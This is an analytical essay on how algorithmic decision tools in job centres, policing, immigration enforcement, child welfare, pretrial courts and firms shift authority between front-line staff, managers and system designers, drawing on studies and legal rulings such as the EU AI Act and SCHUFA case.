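Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored every entry from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2 percent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. It also reports that the interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers, so a clerk who asked about the main obstacle to finding work had to choose one of 22 options.

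The clerk could accept or refuse the resulting profile. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, cites early statistics showing that clerks overrode the software for just under 1 in 100 of the people profiled. Clerks handled every case, so the low rate can't be explained by the software referring only some cases to a human, as it could be at a lender that decides most applications automatically.

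Some clerks may have agreed with the profiles, and others may have steered the answers during the interview, as the officer in Virginia did. But AlgorithmWatch says that staff mostly lacked time to consider the decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if a decision was later questioned. That suggests at least part of the 99 percent was deference. The Ministry of Labour had intended the tool to be advisory, but it also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, and these aims conflicted because each override made decisions less uniform.

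In Virginia, by contrast, fear of being blamed for a later crime led some officers to override recommendations to release people charged with rape or child sexual abuse. Whether fear of blame makes staff defer therefore depends on which decision would get them into trouble.

### A risk level that police could only raise

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organization Eticas, describes the version introduced in 2019. An officer completes a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme".

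The level determines what protection the woman receives and how soon the police must reassess her case. They have 72 hours at the extreme level, 7 days at high, 30 days at medium and 60 days at low. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, officers discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time, while women with the highest scores may get an alarm button or a guard at their home. In 2021, 87 percent of active cases were at the two lowest levels. When the developers set the thresholds for an earlier version of the form, they considered how many women the police had the resources to protect and how many dangerous cases they might miss.

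In the version that Eticas audited, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about VioGén, gives a reason for treating overestimates and underestimates differently. Many police measures focus on the victim, so overestimating the danger does relatively little harm to the accused man's rights, whereas missing real danger can leave a woman unprotected. The book calls the choice of acceptable error rates a normative decision, not a mathematical one. It also warns that too much intervention in low-risk cases can be counterproductive, so raising the level isn't always safer.

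Officers kept the automatic level in 95 percent of cases, according to a 2014 thesis that Eticas cites. The one-way rule makes this figure hard to interpret. The 95 percent would include cases where an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it, and cases already at "extreme", which could not be raised. The thesis also predates the 2019 form.

Elsewhere in its audit, Eticas says that 95 percent of officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from saying that officers kept 95 percent of the levels. If every officer raised one level in 20, officers would keep 95 percent of the levels, but no officer would always accept the software's answer. Eticas concludes that the police are delegating their agency to the system. A 2020 study it cites supports this better than the 95 percent figure does, because it found that officers relied more on the automatic level when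 the pandemic increased their workload.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid. In 2022 the VioGén software rated her at low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Officers were allowed to raise the rating, but that power helps only if they have the time and a reason to doubt the software. A single case cannot show whether officers would have recognised the danger without the software, and The Star also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

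VioGén can also involve other people when a busy officer doesn't disagree with its first score. Since 2019, it has calculated a separate risk of homicide. If that risk is high enough, the software marks the case as one of "special relevance" and attaches a notice to judges and prosecutors recommending an expert assessment. The protocol for its successor, VioGén-2, in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025), also provides for such alerts. This kind of escalation still depends on the answers the officer entered.

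### Software that chooses the next file

The UK Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool uses "business rules" to recommend what immigration action staff should consider next. These rules include or exclude records that meet certain conditions. The aim is to free staff from searching for the next suitable record so they have more time for casework.

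An official can reject a recommendation only if the software brings the record to her attention. An override rate would not measure how leaving out other records affects which people the Home Office pursues first, just as it would not measure the effect of hiring software that screens out applicants.

The rules for responding to a recommendation also seem to favour acceptance. The campaign group Privacy International says in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one. The group argues that officials facing demanding targets and a backlog of cases will find it easier to accept recommendations than to examine them critically.

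Lawyers for people affected by these decisions, quoted in Privacy International's announcement of a complaint about the tool, say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. Their evidence shows that outsiders cannot check what the official considered, but an official who wrote nothing down may still have thought carefully. Showing that officials rubber-stamp recommendations would take at least a count of how many they accept and reject, and some record of how much work went into each decision.

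### When the score itself was wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool produces a risk score from public records. At the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

A technical fault made some of these scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family and the call.

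Comparing how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores tells us more than an overall override rate could. It is also unusually direct evidence that people can catch a tool's errors during ordinary work. But these errors came from faulty inputs, and a worker may notice them because the score doesn't fit the file. A model that consistently overestimates the risk for one group of families would be much harder to spot. On that question, Riley cites a separate study by Cheng and colleagues (2022), which suggests that caseworkers' overrides can reduce racial disparities.

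The Allegheny result also shows that workers can still make useful overrides when they need a supervisor's consent. Polish clerks could refuse a profile without such consent, but rarely did. Time, information and a supervisor willing to listen may matter more than the number of steps in the procedure.

### Should the law require human oversight?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Reviewers often accept bad recommendations, and when they do override, they often override the wrong ones. These policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a system she did not choose and could not realistically correct.

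Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, before they introduce the algorithm. The public should then be able to review that justification. This would move the burden from the clerk, who has a few minutes for each case, to the agency that bought the tool.

Poland's low override rate fits Green's argument, as does the hiring experiment in which participants followed racially biased recommendations. Allegheny is the best counterexample among the public agencies. Human reviewers can also notice that conditions have changed, as car-loan underwriters did during the pandemic, and the people affected can explain unusual circumstances to them. An agency that removed its reviewers would lose these advantages without improving the tool.

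Much of the dispute is about what an agency should do when it doesn't know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Green argues that a weak check can be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a tool they would otherwise have rejected. Someone who favours keeping the reviewers might still think a weak check is better than none. An agency could get some of the missing evidence by putting known errors into test cases and counting how many its staff found. The fault in Allegheny created a similar test by accident.

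Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on that output too much, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

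These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

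Article 14 does not generally require a person to review every decision, though data protection law separately restricts decisions made without any human involvement. Article 14 also does not set the width of a referral band or a minimum override rate. A minimum rate would be a bad test because staff could meet it by overriding at random. Much will depend on what regulators and courts accept as effective oversight. Polish clerks could refuse the software's profile, but they had little time to consider doing so and some reason to fear the consequences.

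## Does AI move authority from local managers to headquarters?

A company with several sites has to choose which decisions to leave to site managers and which to make at headquarters. Prediction tools could shift authority in either direction. If headquarters receives detailed data and forecasts from every factory, it can judge local conditions without asking the factory managers, so it has less reason to leave decisions to them. But the same forecasts could help factory managers solve problems themselves that they used to refer to headquarters.

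This disagreement began long before organizations adopted AI. *Towards data-driven decision making* (Szukits and Móricz, 2023) traces the debate back to 1958, when Leavitt and Whisler argued that computers would return delegated decisions to top management. Later surveys instead linked the use of computers across departments to decentralization.

### Solving a problem or passing it up

Economist Luis Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies shows how both predictions could be right. Workers in the model solve common problems themselves and pass rarer ones to a manager, who may pass the rarest further up. Learning to solve a problem and asking someone else both cost money, so the firm has to choose how much each level should know.

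In a simplified version, a factory should handle a type of problem itself if

times the problem arises each year × cost of referring it to headquarters > yearly cost of keeping the knowledge at the factory.

Suppose each referral costs 200 in time and delay, and keeping the knowledge at the factory costs 1,000 a year. The factory should handle a fault that arises eight times a year, because referring it would cost 1,600. It should refer a fault that arises four times a year, because doing so would cost only 800. The table shows who handles each fault when one of the costs halves.

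| | Fault arising 8 times a year | Fault arising 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | Factory | Headquarters |
| Knowledge costs 500 instead of 1,000 | Factory | Factory |
| A referral costs 100 instead of 200 | Headquarters | Headquarters |

Cheaper knowledge moves decisions down to the factory, and cheaper communication moves them up to headquarters.

In *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues studied firms in the United States and seven European countries. Factory managers had more autonomy where they used enterprise resource planning software, which brings a company's operating data together in one system. Production workers had more autonomy where they used software for designing and making parts. In firms that used either kind of software, each manager also supervised more people.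 Both managers and workers had less autonomy where firms used data networks. The results held when the researchers used differences in telecommunication costs caused by national regulation, which are unlikely to reflect how any one firm prefers to organize itself.

A prediction tool can make information easier both to obtain locally and to send to headquarters. A factory manager can use it to see which machine is likely to fail, and the firm can also use it to summarize conditions at the factory as a number for headquarters. The theoretical model therefore doesn't predict whether adopting such a tool will move authority toward local managers or toward headquarters.

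### Less delegation in American factories

The largest study of this question, *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023), suggests that authority does move to headquarters. It examined more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants, using a Census Bureau survey that covered 2010 and 2015.

The U.S. Census Bureau's draft questionnaire, *2015 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* (2015), shows how the survey measured delegation. Plants with a headquarters elsewhere reported where the company made decisions about hiring permanent full-time staff, pay rises of at least 10 percent, new products, prices and advertising. The main answer options were only at the plant, only at headquarters, or both. Plants also reported how much they could spend on equipment and other fixed assets without permission, in bands from under $1,000 to $1 million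 or more. Other questions covered who chose what data to collect and how often the plant relied on statistical models to forecast variables such as demand or production.

Labro and colleagues found that plants that used more predictive analytics delegated fewer decisions to local managers. These plants also spent less on managers' pay, and headquarters had more control over their data gathering. According to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a summary from Labro's university, the shift to headquarters appeared in both marketing and personnel decisions. Labro attributes this to data replacing what only the plant manager used to know. For example, if headquarters can forecast demand for a product, it can set the price without the manager's help.

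At plants that lost authority, targets became more accurate and more long-term, and bonuses, promotions and dismissals depended more on meeting them. The researchers had expected companies to tie pay less closely to performance at these plants. A plant manager might therefore have less say over prices and staffing while his career depended more on the results. Amazon's vendor managers were in a similar position when they had to answer for the profits on orders that software had placed.

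Managerial payroll fell at these plants, which suggests that they needed fewer managers, although payroll can also fall because managers earn less. The number of workers hardly changed, but plants relied more on part-time and temporary staff with flexible schedules.

### Did the analytics cause the change?

The main findings are associations, and the cause could run the other way. A company that has already decided to centralize may buy forecasting software to help it do so. Szukits and Móricz describe researchers who argue that companies tend to choose technology that reinforces their existing distribution of power. In one study that Szukits and Móricz cite, Pinsonneault and Kraemer found that information technology was associated with fewer middle managers in organizations that made decisions centrally and more in organizations that did not.

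As a check, an earlier version of the factory study, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* (2019), relied on increases in government demand for data and found similar results. If a regulator makes a plant collect more data, the plant may start using it for forecasts, whatever headquarters thinks about delegation. Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021), in *The Power of Prediction*, used the same idea and survey to argue that predictive analytics raises productivity.

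But this check is convincing only if government demand for data affects delegation solely through analytics. New environmental rules, for example, might lead headquarters to take decisions away from a plant to control compliance, even if nobody uses analytics. The check makes it less likely that centralization came before analytics, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

The survey answers also have weaknesses. In 2015, the Census Bureau asked plants to recall how things had been in 2010. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the respondent was typically a senior plant manager or an accounting expert, who may have misremembered. The questions may also capture formal authority better than real authority. If a plant manager proposes every price and headquarters routinely approves it, the respondent might answer "both" even though the manager effectively sets the prices.

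Other evidence suggests that technology can centralize decisions in firms that did not start out centralized. *Programmable Automation and the Locus of Decision-Making Power* followed firms over time and found that programmable automation moved authority over day-to-day production up the hierarchy, even though firms that had decentralized those decisions were more likely to adopt it. The hierarchy also became flatter, but power over strategic decisions did not move. Programmable automation is a different technology from forecasting, so this result is stronger evidence that technology can centralize decisions than it is for Labro and colleagues' finding.

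The factory results also concern fairly simple forms of prediction. Over 70 percent of the plants that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied already used some predictive analytics in 2010, while machine learning use was still quite low in the United States as late as 2018. Generative AI could change both factors in Garicano's model. An assistant that answers a technician's questions makes knowledge easier to acquire at the factory, and one that summarises every factory's reports for an executive makes communication easier. The factory data end in 2015, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

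### More delegation in Swiss firms

In contrast, a study of Swiss organizations found that firms using HR analytics left more decisions to people lower in the hierarchy than firms that did not use it (Lehmann 2026, *HR analytics*). HR analytics means using data about employees and their work to make personnel decisions. Examples include finding out why people resign, forecasting how many staff a shift will need, and spotting signs of strain before someone falls ill.

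In Lehmann's theory, unlike Garicano's model, headquarters may keep a decision to itself because it cannot tell whether a local manager is acting in the company's interest. Data that make the manager's conduct easier to check therefore make delegation less risky. Analytics can also give managers new information about their own teams, which is another reason to let them decide. But analytics can weaken the case for delegation too, by giving headquarters information that only the local manager used to have or by automating the decision.

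Lehmann's German summary, *HR-Analytics* (2026), puts the sample at just under 500 firms. It reports that in firms with HR analytics, middle managers made more of the strategic decisions that top management would otherwise have made, and employees without management duties made more of the operating decisions. The difference came mainly from decisions about planning work, defining tasks and making investments.

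To make the two groups of firms comparable, Lehmann gave more weight to firms whose choice about HR analytics was unusual given their characteristics, and adjusted for differences in size, industry, strategy, culture and technology. These methods cannot remove differences the survey did not measure. For example, a chief executive who trusts her staff might both give them data and let them decide, in which case the software did not cause the delegation. The Swiss study is therefore no stronger than the American one as causal evidence, and it is much smaller.

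Lehmann attributes the difference from Labro and colleagues' result to the type of technology. HR analytics ranges from simple dashboards to software that manages people automatically, and studies of such software sometimes find that employees lose authority. A dashboard that a team leader can read probably affects her authority differently from a demand forecast that goes to headquarters. Lehmann advises managers who want to strengthen their employees' role to share data with employees quickly and to use tools that support decisions without fully automating those decisions. If that advice is right, the same software could have opposite effects in two firms, depending on who sees its output.

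Headquarters also has to be able to combine data from its sites. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), a study of German companies, reports that many have historically run separate HR systems at each regional office or subsidiary, which makes advanced analytics difficult. Works councils, which represent employees, may also have to approve the use of AI in HR. One interviewee said that companies increasingly move HR functions to affiliates or global service centres to avoid negotiating over sensitive analytics. In those cases, work leaves the local office partly because of the rules on AI, before anyone has shown that software can replace local knowledge.

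### Central data without data-driven decisions

A headquarters that takes control of data may not use it much. Szukits and Móricz surveyed executives at 305 Hungarian companies with at least 50 employees in the spring of 2022. They asked about "centralization in data use", meaning giving lower-level managers less access to analytical results and delegating less to them. They also asked how much the company relied on data at each stage of a decision, from identifying a problem to monitoring the result.

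Companies with a stronger culture of analysis both centralized data use more and made more data-driven decisions. Centralization does not seem to explain the data-driven decisions, because the two were not significantly associated. Szukits and Móricz had expected them to be, reasoning that executives with better information would rely on it more and set an example for everyone else.

The finding weakens the argument that a company must concentrate authority at the top to benefit from analytics, but a survey of this size could miss a small effect of centralization. The measure of centralization also partly reflects whether managers want to concentrate decisions, not just whether they have done so. All the answers came from senior executives, who may not know how much their subordinates decide in practice.

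Centralizing local decisions can have drawbacks even when headquarters uses its data. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023), which is not about AI, modelled what would happen if the LCBO, Ontario's government-owned liquor retailer, moved inventory decisions from store managers to headquarters. Headquarters can take days or weeks to receive and process information from stores, and the delay makes stock decisions worse. But store managers vary in skill, and a central system that draws on the best managers can limit the harm done by the others. The study favours combining local decisions with central control. Better software could shorten the delay and so strengthen the case for centralizing, but headquarters would still lack store managers' soft information.

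### When the best plan crosses several jobs

Headquarters can also gain authority because an algorithm works better when it handles several people's decisions together. Valentine, Pratt and colleagues (2024), in *The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, spent ten months observing a large online clothing retailer that they call AlgoCo. Each buyer there planned the stock for one segment, such as men's denim or plus-size women's denim. Data scientists built an algorithm to recommend a set of styles to each buyer, based on past sales and the measures the company used to judge that buyer's performance.

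The buyers then noticed that the algorithm recommended a different, higher-scoring plan when it planned for a whole team instead of one person. Suppose two buyers can each stock ten styles. The first buyer's tenth style would earn 4,000, while the second has an eleventh that would earn 9,000. Each has chosen the best ten for her own segment, but the company would gain 5,000 by giving one of the first buyer's places to the second. Neither buyer has the authority to make that exchange, but a manager above them does.

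At AlgoCo, the wider search also found styles that the division into segments had hidden, such as masculine-styled clothes for women, and items from different buyers' segments that went well together. Retailers had divided the work by segment for more than a century because no one person could plan the entire stock. The algorithm could, and the company began to reconsider how it divided decisions between roles.

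This reason for centralizing differs from the one Labro and colleagues give. Even if headquarters knew no more about denim than the denim buyer, it would still have a reason to take over part of her decision, because her choices affect what other buyers should stock. Giving her better data would not remove that reason.

Valentine and colleagues studied one department of a company they chose for its success with algorithms. The company employed over 100 data scientists. They cite earlier research in which employees at other workplaces protected the existing arrangement by undermining the algorithm or limiting its influence. The better plans at AlgoCo were better only by the measures the company had given the algorithm, which could miss a new trend, as at Zalando. A plan for the whole team gives a buyer less room to act on her own judgement and makes it harder to say who is responsible if her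 segment sells poorly. Some of her authority may go to the manager above her, and some to the data scientists who decide how many segments the algorithm should plan at once.

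## How much is decided by those who design the model, sell it and set its thresholds?

The data scientists at AlgoCo influenced every buyer's plan by choosing how many segments the algorithm should handle at once. Such a choice is made before any individual case and applies to all the cases that follow. When it replaces the judgement of the staff who handle cases, authority shifts upstream to people who can include court officials and legislators as well as vendors and managers.

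### Choices made before the first case

Designing a model includes deciding what it predicts. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, report six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. One project aimed to improve the "leads" the company sold to car dealers, the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car. A good lead could mean someone likely to buy, someone a dealer would finance, or someone who would repay. The team lacked data on dealers' decisions, so it settled on predicting whether a person's credit score was above or below 500. Passi and Barocas found that such definitions come from negotiation and the available data, and seldom from explicit discussion of fairness. Dealers can reject the leads they receive, but they have no say over people the definition has already excluded.

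Designers also choose which facts affect a tool's output. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, uses a tool that rates how likely a person is to abscond. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, report that the rating was originally based on family stability, property, legal representation and a stable address. From February 2015, it depended mainly on when the person had entered the country. An officer might still learn in an interview that a recent arrival had a settled family and a lawyer, but those facts no longer lowered the rating much.

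Managers then decide how much one kind of mistake matters compared with another. The lender in the earlier example lost 1,000 on a default and gave up 250 by refusing a good borrower, so it approved applicants with a default risk below 20 percent. If its managers decide that a default costs only 500, because they expect to recover more of the debt, the limit rises to 33 percent. People with a risk of 25 percent now get loans, although the model and the applicants are the same.

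The people who set up a system also choose what its users see on the screen. Zara's managers accepted more of the system's prices after the company changed the display, and Anthropic has changed the approval default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Labels can also mislead. According to Evans and Koulish (2020), ICE supervisors saw "risk" levels that had come to reflect the government's enforcement priorities. A supervisor who wanted to consider only danger would have had to work out that the rating no longer measured it.

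### One threshold and 150 overrides

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year, and its software recommends approval at a score of 620 or above. Loan officers override 150 recommendations, 80 of them to approve applicants who scored between 610 and 619. A total of 800 applicants score in that range.

A manager now lowers the threshold to 610. The screen shows "approve" for all 800, and the officers refuse 40 of them. If the officers would have refused those 40 under the old threshold too, and would still approve the 80, the number of people whose outcome changes is

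800 − 80 − 40 = 680.

The manager has changed more than four times as many outcomes as the officers did through all their overrides. The officers still decide the other 120 cases by their own judgement, because they would reach the same decisions at either threshold.

The result depends on how many applicants fall between the two thresholds and how readily officers follow the screen. If only 100 applicants fell in that range, the manager could change at most 100 outcomes, fewer than the officers' 150. To measure how much a setting affects decisions in practice, researchers need to study an organization that changes the setting but keeps the same staff.

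### A tool that stopped recommending release

In 2017, ICE made such a change to its Risk Classification Assessment, software it had introduced across the country in January 2013 to help decide whether to detain immigrants during their deportation cases. Koulish and Evans explain that the software combined database records with interview answers to rate each person's risk of flight and danger to the public as low, medium or high. It then recommended release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or it left the choice to a supervisor. An officer had to agree with the recommendation or give reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision.

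On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its tool could make. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, told Quartz that the change brought ICE's processes into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. It could still refer a case to a supervisor, although ICE had also cut those referrals by two-thirds. Some press reports wrongly said it recommended detention every time.

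*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measured the effect by comparing decisions made shortly before and after that date. The people in the two groups should have been much alike, so a sudden change probably came from the software. The chance of release, outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent.

Officers overrode the new recommendations only slightly more often than the old ones. If they had been judging each person independently, they would have overridden the new ones often enough to keep releasing about as many people as before. When an officer did order a release, the supervisor was more likely than before to overrule it.

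Hausman reports, however, that before the change officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. The tool therefore had limited power to get people released, yet removing its release recommendations still halved the number of releases.

In 2017 ICE changed both the recommendations and the flight-risk scores, and Hausman cannot separate the two effects. The data also lack nationality and race, so the study can't show whether the change affected some groups more than others. The officers may follow the recommendations partly because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. Kentucky's judges, for example, set money bail in about half the cases where the state recommended against it. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never override a recommendation to detain.

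### Officers who changed the tool

Officers also influenced the algorithm. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million ICE assessments from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the algorithm. Officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, and the Obama administration edited the algorithm to reduce their objections.

According to Koulish and Evans, ICE could change four settings: the points for each fact, the severity of each offence, the scores that separated low from medium and high risk, and the recommendation for each combination of ratings. In February 2015, for example, it raised drug possession from a low-severity offence to one that produced a medium rating for danger. A person with the same history could then get a harsher recommendation without being any more dangerous.

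In ICE's New York City office, supervisors overrode about 15 percent of the tool's recommendations for people with a low danger rating in February 2017. The override rate peaked at almost 40 percent in May, then dropped quickly in June, once the tool had stopped recommending release. As with Alibaba's packers, the rate fell because the software's recommendations had moved closer to what staff were already doing.

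The Secretary of Homeland Security had instructed officers in February 2017 to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever a person's criminal history, so these supervisors were not simply imposing their own views. Because that instruction was already in force, it doesn't easily explain a sudden fall in releases on 5 June. The two studies are consistent if political leaders changed the policy, many supervisors followed it straight away, and the software then made many of the remaining decisions conform to it. Officers' objections had helped shape the tool, but the agency's leadership decided which ones to build into it.

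ICE had also changed the tool earlier, in February 2015, so that it no longer recommended bond. Of the people the New York office detained when the law did not require it, 14 percent could leave on bond in 2014, compared with one person out of 1,525 in 2016. ICE changed its arrest priorities at about the same time, so the change to the tool may not explain the whole drop.

Few outsiders could see any of this. Evans and Koulish needed four years and several rounds of litigation to obtain the scoring method, and the immigration judges who reviewed ICE's detention decisions did not see the tool's result. An agency can also restrict release openly. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* describes a written ICE policy from July 2025 that bars the release of people it classes as "applicants for admission", except through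 a procedure called parole. A lawyer can read that policy and dispute it in court, but it is much harder to challenge the removal of an option from a menu.

### The tables behind pretrial recommendations

The Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial, scores defendants the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own table for turning the scores into a recommendation, as *Triage Score* (2026) explains. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) notes that the scoring weights are public and that the table follows fixed rules, so the same scores and charge always produce the same recommendation. A defendant's lawyer can therefore check how the court's staff arrived at the recommendation, which people in ICE custody could not do.

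The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, an initiative that helps courts use the tool, describes how to write the table. The local team that writes it usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, and pretrial and victim services staff. The team draws a grid with the score for missing court on one side and the score for new crime on the other. Then, with a typical defendant in mind, it chooses a level of supervision for each box. At first, nobody knows how often local people with a given score miss court or commit new crimes, so the team may have to begin with figures from elsewhere. APPR advises revising the table once local results come in.

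The same person can get very different treatment under different tables. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015) sets out Arizona's version, and the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* sets out that city's. The comparison below excludes Arizona's extra rules for particular charges.

| Defendant | Arizona's 2015 table | New Orleans table |
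|---|---|---|
| Scores 2 on both scales | Release without conditions | Release without supervision |
| Scores 2 on both scales, with the flag for violent crime | Maximum conditions, if released | Release with light administrative supervision |
| Scores 6 on both scales | Maximum conditions, if released | Detention hearing |

The tool gives both defendants in the middle row the same results, so the difference in their conditions comes entirely from the people who wrote the tables. Under Arizona's table, anyone with the flag goes straight to the strictest conditions, while under New Orleans's table, the flag raises the level by one step.

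They also disagree about whether a table should recommend detention at all. APPR leaves detention out, because the law determines who is eligible for it and the table applies only after a judge has decided on release. A sample table from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance presumes detention for violent felony charges. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) lists many charges, including carjacking and first-degree robbery, that lead to "No Release Recommended".

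Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023), in *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, collected the tables that 29 Indiana counties used to combine a defendant's charge and risk score into a pretrial recommendation. The counties all used the same risk tool, and their tables gave the charge more weight than the risk assessment. Based on how often judges usually follow such tables, the researchers estimate that the assessment probably explains only 20 to 36 percent of the variation in decisions. A county could buy a more accurate tool and see little change in whom its judges release, because its table would still give more weight to the charge.

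People who never handle bail cases have also had a say in New Jersey's table. In April 2017, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2017) asked the courts to consider changing the tool and the table, after hearing from police and prosecutors. A state law signed on 30 June 2022 then required pretrial staff to recommend no release for certain gun charges, and New Jersey Courts (2022) issued a revised table to match. Legislators had in effect set the recommendation for future defendants facing those charges. Judges could still depart from it, but Kentucky's experience suggests that many would not.

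The people who decide what a tool recommends sometimes work in the courts that use it. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), courts, public defenders and prosecutors choose the recommendations together. A judge on the local team gives up some freedom in her own cases but gains influence over her colleagues' cases. A judge who joins the court later receives recommendations she had no say in choosing.

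### From street-level officials to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis described this kind of change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), before machine learning was common in government. They drew on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen or reads the file and interprets the rules for that case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles the case but enters the facts into software that structures the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

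Designers still exercise discretion in the last of these. A law may not make clear, for example, when a student counts as living away from home. A street-level official settles the question one student at a time, perhaps inconsistently, whereas a designer has to settle it once, in code, for every student. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the lawyers, policy staff and software experts who translate laws into code acquire a power that resembles lawmaking, although nobody elected them and the usual checks on officials were not designed for them.

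Their account fits agencies that make very large numbers of decisions from a few recorded facts, such as speeding fines based on a number plate, a speed and a limit. It fits less well where staff must interpret a person's situation, as the Allegheny hotline workers did when they noticed that a score did not match what they knew about a family. Another limit is that the Dutch agencies' software applied explicit rules, whereas a machine-learning model derives weights from past cases. Its designers choose the data and what the model predicts, but they may be unable to say how it will treat an unusual applicant, so some of the authority that clerks lose does not become deliberate control by anyone else.

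ICE's tool belongs in the middle category because an officer and a supervisor reviewed every recommendation. The 2017 results show that designers can gain much of the power Bovens and Zouridis describe without removing people from the process.

### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision, in order to avoid a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal alone had counted as a decision, the lender would have had to explain it without knowing how the score was calculated.

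European data protection law prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. After the ruling, a company that calculates scores, and so holds part of the real authority over the decision, cannot avoid these rules merely because another company issues the refusal.

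The ruling applies only if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and a high refusal rate among low scorers isn't enough to prove that it does. Few banks could calculate how often their staff defer to the score, so a court is more likely to look at whether staff had the time, information and permission to reach a different conclusion.

The Court returned to scoring in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to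 the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

An explanation of this kind could help a customer correct a wrong address or an old debt, but it would not let her change the threshold or contest the company's choice of what to predict. The scoring company and its clients make those decisions unless a regulator or legislature intervenes.

### Clients who change or ignore the software

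Organizations do not always accept what designers and vendors decide. Jurisdictions that use the Public Safety Assessment reconfigure it whenever they rewrite their tables, and Indiana's counties gave the risk scores less weight than the charge. The academic medical centre with 48 drug alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it, and the Chinese small-business lender put loan officers back in charge after two and a half years of automatic decisions.

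Local offices can also leave a tool unused. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, a 2024 audit found that ICE had not run the risk assessment for 33 percent of the people it detained in the 2023 financial year. The New York and Newark offices completed every required assessment, but Houston completed 31 percent and Denver 25 percent. Officers in Houston claimed that each field office had the authority to "do things their way".

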